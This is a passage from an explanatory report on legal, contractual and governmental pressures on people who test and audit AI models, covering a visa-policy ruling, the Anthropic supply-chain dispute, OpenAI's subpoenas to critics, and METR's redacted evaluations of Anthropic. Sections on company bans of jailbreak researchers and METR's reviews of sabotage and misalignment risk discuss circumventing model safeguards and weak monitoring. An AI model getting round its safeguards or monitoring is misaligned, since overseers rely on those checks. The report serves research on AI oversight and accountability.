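The government called these fears unproven. Boasberg replied that the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and that Rubio had told others doing the same work to "reverse course". The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not connect their deleted posts to any official's request, whereas Rubio had announced whom he was punishing and why.

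### Why the policy probably violated the First Amendment

The coalition asked Boasberg to suspend the whole policy, not just one use of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required judges in such cases to determine what a measure covers, identify its unconstitutional uses, and compare them with the constitutional ones. The plaintiff wins only if the unconstitutional uses are substantial by comparison.

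The government said that its policy covered only people who help foreign governments censor Americans. Its lawyer told Boasberg that someone who merely argued for content moderation, and had no link to a foreign government, had "nothing to fear". Boasberg asked how the researchers and nonprofit leaders on Rubio's list fitted that description. The lawyer said he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people. Boasberg did not let the government set aside their cases after it had used them as a public warning.

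The policy therefore covered ordinary research, ratings and advocacy, but only on one side of a political argument. Foreigners had reason to worry if they wanted platforms to remove more posts, but not if they wanted fewer removed. The First Amendment almost always forbids the government from penalising speech for the opinion it expresses, and Boasberg said that calling the opinion "censorship" did not change that.

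The government's strongest argument was that judges must defer to the president's officials on immigration. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries because it could see a legitimate security reason for them. Boasberg distinguished that case because those limits were neutral on their face and followed a worldwide review of how foreign governments share information. The State Department had done no comparable review, and its instructions singled out work that favours content moderation. The policy also burdened an American organisation and people already living in the United States, who have stronger constitutional claims than people applying from abroad. Boasberg thought the policy would probably fail even under the lenient test the government proposed.

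An appeals court could still defer more to the government, particularly over visas for people who have never lived in the United States. Boasberg also had limited evidence. The department never released the December cable, so he relied on an NPR report of it, though the government acknowledged the cable existed. He took the reasons for the five sanctions largely from the coalition's complaint. The government had the missing records and could have produced them to show that its policy was narrower.

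### The part of the policy that may be lawful

Boasberg accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. He said the Brazilian case fitted that purpose, whatever its merits. Breton's was "at most a closer case", because he had written to Musk as a European commissioner but had left office before Rubio acted. The same purpose might also cover private people who work with such officials.

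That part seemed minor compared with a standing instruction to check every covered visa applicant for moderation work. Boasberg cited a *Washington Post* report that the department itself had found no evidence that EU countries were abusing the Digital Services Act to censor online content. He said this supported his conclusion but that he did not rely on it.

On 14 July 2026 Boasberg suspended the policy until the case ends. He chose a stay, which removes a policy's legal force, instead of an injunction, which orders officials to do or not do something. An immigration statute limits injunctions against the deportation rules, but an appeals court had held three weeks earlier that the statute does not limit stays. A stay also covers more than the people who sued. The immigration law firm Fragomen (2026) advised that this one applied to all affected visa applicants and holders, although officers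 could still check applicants' online activity for other reasons.

Boasberg did not rule on whether the government could deport Ahmed or bar any of the other four, whether the policy was too vague, or whether Rubio's threats amounted to unconstitutional coercion. He also refused to forbid the government from using information from the lawsuit to act against members, because the stay had reduced the danger and the remaining risk was still hypothetical. Members who had described their fears in public court filings therefore had no special protection if the government found another reason to investigate them.

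In August the coalition asked Boasberg to clarify what the stay covered, and the government opposed the request. Boasberg granted part of it on 1 October and ordered more argument on the rest. On 4 November he ruled that the stay also covers a disputed provision, called "paragraph 8" in the filings. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a list of filings kept by the coalition's lawyers, lists no appeal up to that date. The government can still win in Boasberg's final decision.

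### Would the ruling protect someone who tests AI models?

The cable's categories already include many people who work on AI. A developer's employee who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may well work on a trust-and-safety team, and someone who checks the developer's models against European law does compliance work. The December instructions gave officers reason to refuse visas to both, and the stay suspends those instructions for them just as it does for someone who studies Facebook.

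Suppose one of the two auditors who sent a chatbot 5,000 prompts applies to renew a work visa. While the policy is suspended, an officer can't use it to refuse the renewal over the applicant's past work in trust and safety. The stay may not protect the applicant if the officer gives a different reason, or almost none.

Much of Boasberg's reasoning would apply to a new policy aimed at AI testers. He held that the First Amendment protects research, publication, requests for data and private discussion among researchers, and this protection doesn't depend on the technology they study. He also included reports and ratings among the activities that the government had wrongly treated as censorship. Auditors could therefore rely on the ruling even if they published only the 8 percent rate of dangerous answers, without making recommendations.

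AI auditors would find it harder to show that the government was punishing one side of a debate. Boasberg could contrast people who want more moderation with people who want less. AI has a similar dispute over whether chatbots should refuse more requests, and a policy against people who want more refusals would probably fail for the same reason. But a government might instead exclude every foreigner who tests American models, whatever they found, and say that it was protecting trade secrets or national security. That policy would not obviously favour an opinion, so the coalition's lawyers would need another argument. Boasberg did not decide how much deference such a neutral immigration policy would deserve.

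The legitimate part of the policy might also matter more for AI, because governments do some of the testing. An evaluator at the UK AI Security Institute who tests a model with the developer's agreement isn't coercing anyone. A European official who threatens to fine an American developer over its chatbot's answers looks more like Breton. A private laboratory that runs tests for that official falls between the two, since Boasberg left room for action against private people who help foreign officials. The US government would still have to explain whose protected speech was being suppressed, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers.

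AI auditors would also need a plaintiff that could prove it faced a real threat. The coalition had an established membership, a record of cancelled work and two member organisations whose leaders Rubio had named. A few independent testers who had heard rumours of a new policy would struggle to prove such a threat.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest AI case so far concerns a developer, Anthropic. The company said its model Claude was not yet safe enough to control weapons that kill without human involvement or to help with mass surveillance of Americans, and it wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for either purpose. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary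 Injunction* sets out both positions.

Between 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures in March. Law360's *Department Of War Appeals Injunction Over Anthropic Supply Chain Designation* (2026) reports that she found the government's conduct "Orwellian" and unconnected to national security interests, and that the government appealed.

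In August Lin went further and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then she had the government's official record of its reasons, which she called "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The breadth of the ban is evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. Any customer may stop buying a product whose supplier restricts its use, but that doesn't explain why a contractor's unrelated office work with Claude would threaten the military.

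The government had designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority held that the risks of new technology fell within the secretary of war's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in mid-November.

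Anthropic can therefore still carry the label in Washington even if it wins in California. The Washington ruling would not easily apply to most independent auditors, because they do not supply technology to the military. But an auditing firm that sold testing software to federal agencies would be a supplier, and the government could claim that the firm's access to sensitive systems was a risk. The firm would then face the same problem that Anthropic had in the appeals court, because judges are reluctant to second-guess a security reason even when the government gives it during a public quarrel. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but few auditors could.

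## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

Auditors can be subpoenaed even if they have no government contract or visa to lose. In 2025, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. Several recipients allege that OpenAI wanted to intimidate them. OpenAI denies this, and no court has found retaliation. The recipients were mainly advocates and watchdogs, not people who test models, though one, The Midas Project, publishes research on how AI companies behave.

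### How the nonprofits came into Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 and founded a rival AI company in 2023. He sued OpenAI in 2024, saying it had broken its promise to operate as a charity, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion to buy it. In April, OpenAI filed counterclaims that called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and the latest of Musk's attacks on the company (OpenAI, 2025). A judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to look for anyone who had helped him.

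*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the other six recipients: Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). None of the seven was a party to the lawsuit. Encode had filed an amicus brief (arguments offered to the court by an outsider) and had supported some of Musk's arguments.

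Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, said that The Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had not filed a brief. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post that collects statements from both sides, quotes him at length. Page was not a neutral observer, because he had worked with several of the subpoena recipients on an open letter about the restructuring, but anyone can check who filed a brief.

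### What OpenAI asked for

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the nine requests that the company had sent to Encode. Five asked about ties to Musk, two of which also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth asked about Musk's offer and any other attempt to buy OpenAI. The other three applied whether or not Musk was involved:

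- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, or any possible change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

SB 53 is a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Encode had worked on the bill, which legislators were still debating when the subpoena arrived in August.

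The word "all" made the nine requests broad enough to cover lawmakers, journalists and former employees, though none of the requests mentioned them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who received his own subpoena, said it covered private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI staff. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, said his subpoena in practice demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner group he had spoken to about the restructuring.

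Johnston had particular reason to worry about former employees because The Midas Project had co-published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that relied partly on confidential conversations with them. If he had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of them had talked.

Other recipients described similar demands. LASST reportedly had to produce everything it had on two more California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation said OpenAI asked a few specific questions about Musk and Meta, then requested everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure.

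### OpenAI's reasons and the recipients' answers

Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating with its critics. He thought it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the public should know if a group's backers own stakes in rival companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is a fair point, since readers would judge a report on OpenAI's faults differently if a competitor had paid for it.

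OpenAI also had some reason to suspect that Musk was recruiting allies. Court filings showed that he had asked Zuckerberg to help finance the takeover, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015. The evidence against some other groups was much weaker. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called that.

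Encode said that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it. Johnston pointed out that The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, as its tax filing showed. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

Calvin also objected that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the delivery firm had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The visit is weak evidence of intimidation, because someone has to deliver a subpoena and many people are home in the evening.

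The request about SB 53 is harder to explain. Encode's messages to legislators had little to do with whether Musk had harassed OpenAI, but they would have interested a company lobbying on the same bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI had urged the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Kwon said that OpenAI never opposed the bill, and that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Broad initial requests are common, but a three-person group has to hire someone to negotiate.

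The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, which would make the demands careless rather than vindictive. But Kwon defended the subpoenas after seeing the criticism, so OpenAI's leadership at least accepted what the lawyers had done. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, disagreed publicly and wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

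### What the judges said and what OpenAI received

The judges criticised OpenAI's demands for evidence in disputes that did not directly involve the seven nonprofits. In July 2025 the court treated evidence about Musk's takeover offer as relevant, according to an OpenAI filing reported by Quartz. OpenAI then asked for an order requiring Meta to produce documents about the offer. Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from Musk.

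In August a magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August the magistrate ruled that further discovery on Musk's offer and Meta's part in it must wait. The magistrate's scepticism encouraged Calvin and Johnston, but the ruling did not cancel their subpoenas. On 2 October OpenAI also subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, it had already subpoenaed.

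The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had complained in July that the parties "have repeatedly over-litigated this case", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. Her criticism covered both OpenAI's 55 legal defences and Musk's attempt to strike out all of them.

OpenAI seems to have obtained very little from the nonprofits. Encode objected in writing and handed over no documents. Calvin says OpenAI never replied. When Johnston spoke to Field in October, he had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. Kwon wrote that month that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He added that discovery was closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

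The restructuring went ahead that month, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it with conditions. Musk's case continued, and testimony began on 28 April 2026 with Musk as the first witness, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). The court expected the trial to last until about 21 May. The case concerned OpenAI's promises as a charity, so the jury's verdict could not settle whether the company had subpoenaed its critics to punish them.

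### Why insurers turned down The Midas Project

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs. Nobody had sued The Midas Project, but he told Field that every insurer he approached refused, and that at least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The others may have had different reasons, since a one-person group that criticises a very rich company is risky to insure anyway.

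Insurers can refuse to cover a group like this even if they don't expect it to lose in court. A policy for publishers typically pays for the customer's lawyers as well as any damages, so the insurer has to estimate how likely someone is to take legal action, whatever the merits. Insurers commonly ask applicants about past and current disputes, and a subpoena shows that a wealthy company has already noticed the applicant.

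Suppose a small watchdog has a $75,000 budget, and a lawsuit would cost $150,000 to defend. If an insurer thinks the watchdog has a 2 percent chance of being sued each year, it would need to charge $3,000 a year just to cover the expected legal fees. If a subpoena makes the insurer raise its estimate to 10 percent, the price rises to $15,000, a fifth of the watchdog's budget. The insurer may refuse such a small customer rather than spend hours working out the real risk.

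An insurer could offer a cheaper policy that excluded disputes with OpenAI, but those were the disputes Johnston most needed covered. New policies usually exclude disputes the customer already knows about, so a watchdog has to buy insurance before its first legal threat, when the expense is hardest to justify. Without insurance, it risks its whole budget each time it publishes something a company might sue over.

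Lawyers represented Encode without charge, which Calvin estimated saved the organization thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He still called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

### How to fight a third-party subpoena

Anti-SLAPP laws seldom help someone who receives a third-party subpoena, because that person faces no claim for a court to strike. In a federal case such as Musk's, federal rules govern subpoenas anyway.

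Those rules do offer a simpler defence: the recipient of a subpoena for documents can send a written objection, usually within 14 days. The recipient then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order it. Encode objected this way, and OpenAI didn't pursue the matter. A group that doesn't know about the deadline can lose the right to object.

A written objection does not excuse anyone from testifying. Someone who wants to avoid testifying normally has to file a motion to quash, asking a judge to cancel the subpoena. Benjamin Mann, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Anthropic, filed one in 2025 when plaintiffs in another case against OpenAI wanted to question him. In *Non-Party Benjamin J. Mann’s Notice of Motion and Motion to Quash*, his lawyers, Scott and Malone (2025), asked in the alternative for a protective order that could have limited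 the questioning.

A recipient files a motion to quash in the federal court for the district where it must comply, which may be far from the main case. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that allows too little time, requires disclosure of privileged material or imposes an undue burden. The recipient has to prove the burden, preferably with an estimate of the hours and cost, as Mount Sinai did when it resisted the tobacco companies. The judge weighs the burden against the usefulness of the documents and considers whether the other side could get them elsewhere.

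The nonprofits could have argued that OpenAI should ask Musk first. OpenAI was already doing so, and had subpoenaed his associates Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall. In September it complained that the two had not handed over all their messages, according to MLex (2025). OpenAI would therefore have had a reasonable answer to that argument on its requests about Musk, but not on its requests about all of Encode's donors or all its work on SB 53.

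James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost the nonprofits about as much as complying. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

### Fees, donor lists and a judge's approval

Federal rules already require lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden on people they subpoena. A judge who finds that a lawyer has broken this rule must impose a penalty, which can include the recipient's legal fees. But a company that sends an excessive demand and then drops it may never have to defend it before a judge. A stronger rule would make the sender pay the recipient's reasonable costs whenever it abandons or greatly narrows a demand. Judges would need discretion to waive the payment because some senders may have little money, such as a family that needs an auditor's records for its lawsuit against a developer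 over a chatbot's advice.

Donor lists have some protection too. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership list, because exposure would discourage people from joining. The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to private lawsuits in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). If a group shows that disclosure would probably deter its members or supporters, the other side must show that the information is highly relevant, the request is carefully tailored and the information is unavailable elsewhere.

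OpenAI would have struggled to meet that test for a list of every donor. It could have asked for a sworn statement on whether Musk or his companies had given money, a question Johnston said he would gladly have answered. Protecting donors would not necessarily protect the former employees who spoke to The Midas Project, so a watchdog also needs protection for confidential sources.

Requiring a judge to approve subpoenas before they are served would have helped most with the request about SB 53, because OpenAI would have had to justify it before Calvin needed a lawyer. It might not have stopped the questions about the takeover offer, which the court considered relevant in July. A judge who hears only from the sender may also miss problems that the recipient would point out. Requiring approval for every subpoena would slow ordinary lawsuits, so a rule could cover only demands for a group's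 donors, sources or communications about public policy.

In English courts, a party that wants documents from an outsider before trial generally needs a court order, and must show that the documents are likely to matter and that disclosure is necessary. It also normally pays the outsider's costs, including the cost of complying. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to explain to a judge why it needed Encode's messages about SB 53 to answer Musk's lawsuit, and Encode could probably have recovered its costs even if the judge had ordered disclosure.

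## How AI companies control testers' access

OpenAI could subpoena its critics only because it was already fighting a lawsuit. A developer can stop someone from testing its models without going to court, by closing the tester's account or letting an agreement expire. During 2026 some contracted evaluators saw more of AI companies' private information than before, but the companies still chose the evaluators and could remove material from their reports. The US government also began to restrict who could test American models. There is little evidence that these restrictions were retaliation, and better evidence that testers hold back because they will need access again.

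### Bans on uninvited researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The leading companies' terms prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find faults, such as getting around a model's safeguards. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process.

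Some of the companies had promised not to sue people who tested their security, but the promises mostly covered traditional flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and did not cover harmful answers from AI models. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers could not know in advance whether the promise would apply to them. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the wording ambiguous.

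The best-documented ban of that period is that of the artist Reid Southen. He tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material, and published the results with the scientist Gary Marcus as evidence of a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to make new accounts harder to open. Southen co-wrote the safe-harbor paper, so this is largely his own version of events, but the Copyright Office later received evidence of what appears to be the same case.

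Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A company has good reason to discourage infringement, and a tester who asks for a famous film character sends the same prompt as someone who wants to print the character on T-shirts. But Midjourney also had a less legitimate reason to ban Southen, since his images were useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue the company.

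Longpre and colleagues also knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but kept the details private to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check those cases. The paper drew partly on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this kind of research. It therefore can't show how common bans were or how many people had been too worried to start. It describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

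Researchers can avoid a ban by downloading a model, which is one reason so many of them studied Meta's Llama 2. They still needed a licence. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's licence ended if someone used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Meta could not delete the downloaded copy, but the researcher would no longer have permission to use it.

In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said publicly that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, and OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. OpenAI is a competitor, not an independent auditor, but Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. When a company suddenly closes an individual's account, it is unlikely to make a public statement. The individual usually posts a screenshot of the notice,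 which shows that the ban happened but seldom why.

### What the terms allowed in 2025

By 2025 most of the large developers had written rules about getting around safeguards, and the rules left testers in different positions:

- Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without its prior authorization.
- xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, allowed it only for its official red team and people who had its blessing.
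- OpenAI's general terms banned users from bypassing safety measures and did not mention research, although its promise to academic researchers might cover the same conduct.
- Google banned evading safety filters but said it might make exceptions for educational or scientific work.
- Meta's licence for its later Llama models prohibited removing their safety measures, which is a common way to study how well safety training holds up.

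Under Anthropic's and xAI's rules, the two auditors with 5,000 prompts would have to ask permission before trying any jailbreaks. The company could refuse or agree with conditions, and if it agreed, the auditors would no longer be uninvited researchers. Google's rules were worded more favorably, but the auditors could not know whether they qualified for an exception until Google decided.

OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal, but each company heard appeals against its own bans. OpenAI's disclosure policy asked security researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorized its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. This policy suits a security problem such as a stolen password better than a finding about how often a model gives dangerous answers.

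Companies can also object to testing in court. In 2024 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss parts of a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, and accused the newspaper of hacking its products to make them reproduce articles. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign of real legal risk to researchers. The *Times* was an unusual tester because it was suing OpenAI, but red teamers ordinarily use the same method OpenAI complained about, writing prompts until the model produces output it shouldn't.

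### Why a ban system catches testers

A filter can't distinguish a tester's prompts from an attacker's, and asking users who they are isn't reliable, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues, who want companies to protect testers, accept that the main difficulty is distinguishing testers from attackers without significantly burdening developers.

Suppose a filter flags 10,000 accounts in a month for repeated questions about weapons, and 50 of them belong to researchers. If an employee needs 20 minutes to check each account, checking them all takes more than 3,300 hours. If the company instead suspends all 10,000 and 500 people appeal, checking the appeals takes about 170 hours. The company can manage that workload, but some of the people who appeal will be lying, and researchers still lose access while they wait for an answer.

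This explains why a developer might ban researchers without wanting to silence them. The explanation is less convincing when a company offers no appeal, as seemed true of four of the seven companies in 2024, or when it keeps suspending someone after learning who they are.

Formal programmes that give researchers access avoid the filter problem, because the company knows who is testing. But Longpre and colleagues report that applicants often heard nothing back, and that many researchers believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. The companies may have had too few staff to read the applications, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether that was the reason or whether the company had blacklisted them.

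### How METR gained access to Anthropic

Contracted evaluators rarely risk an automated ban, but the developer decides whether they get access at all. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face and others. It said that evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and decided who met them.

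Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this access in September and compared it to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw.

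METR's longest published examination of Anthropic in 2026 was about whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

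That comes to a little over half a year's work for one person. This is a lot for the field, since METR's assessment of four companies earlier in 2026 covered a single month, but it is small for a company of Anthropic's size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. It quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

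### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. A measure that combined scores from many tests gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

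The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could still disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether a finding depended heavily on what was missing. At the top of its report, METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

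The reason for the redactions is plausible. A company's account of how it made its research faster would be valuable to competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI would not want it to spread. But because the report was about the speed of research, almost any strong evidence would also be a trade secret. Readers could see METR's estimate and its uncertainty but could not judge the evidence. Many accepted the conclusion anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the redactions but says the report led many people to expect faster progress.

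METR had earlier agreed to stricter terms with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato later said the report left out some details of a checklist METR had relied on, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected the conclusions. Anthropic's terms gave METR more freedom, but the public saw less of the evidence that mattered, because METR had learned much more at Anthropic and there was more to remove.

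The public also learned details about AI's effect on Anthropic's research that the company had left out of its own public report. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but it omitted how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain.

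### METR's published criticism

METR started reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public would not see. An evaluator who sees only the public version cannot tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a weak argument.

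METR (2026) said in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

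METR then published two versions of its review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second reflected the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR told readers to rely on the first. Publishing only the second would have made the original report look better than it was.

In an October 2026 review, METR considered whether Anthropic's models might pursue aims the company had not intended. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR made its public verdict harsher because examples it had seen in private led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

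In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with the study of research speed, METR again agreed that the danger from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. An evaluator afraid to criticise a company would be unlikely to have published that. Still, all three of the 2026 reviews accepted the company's main claim that the risk was low. That claim may well have been true, but because METR accepted it each time, the reviews can't show what would happen to METR's access if it rejected such a claim.

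### The UK institute in September 2026

Government testers can lose access because of another government. The UK AI Security Institute had usually tested leading models before release, with the developers' agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute then also faced losing access to Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

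Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to wait until the US government had tested their models before giving the institute access. The companies had no dispute with the institute. *Politico* broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. It was less clear what OpenAI had done. Both companies declined to comment to reporters.

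A senior American official told *Politico* that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. This concern is reasonable, because a model good at finding security holes could find them in American government networks. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing models before release, unless the US had always gone first.

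CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. Outsiders therefore could not easily check how long the American tests should take. A delay matters to an institute whose main advantage is seeing a model early. If it gets the model after launch, it can still publish its findings, but the developer can no longer fix a problem before customers encounter it.

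The administration soon reversed the request, the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately comment.

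Nothing in these reports suggests that the White House was punishing the institute for its findings. The request covered two competing companies, the White House gave a security reason for it, and it ended within weeks. It still showed that the institute depends on the American government's consent as well as the developers'. The request was not a legal order, but a company that needs the White House's goodwill may treat a request as one.

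### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the general public. A few days later, on 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it, through an export control directive, to suspend all access by foreign nationals. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

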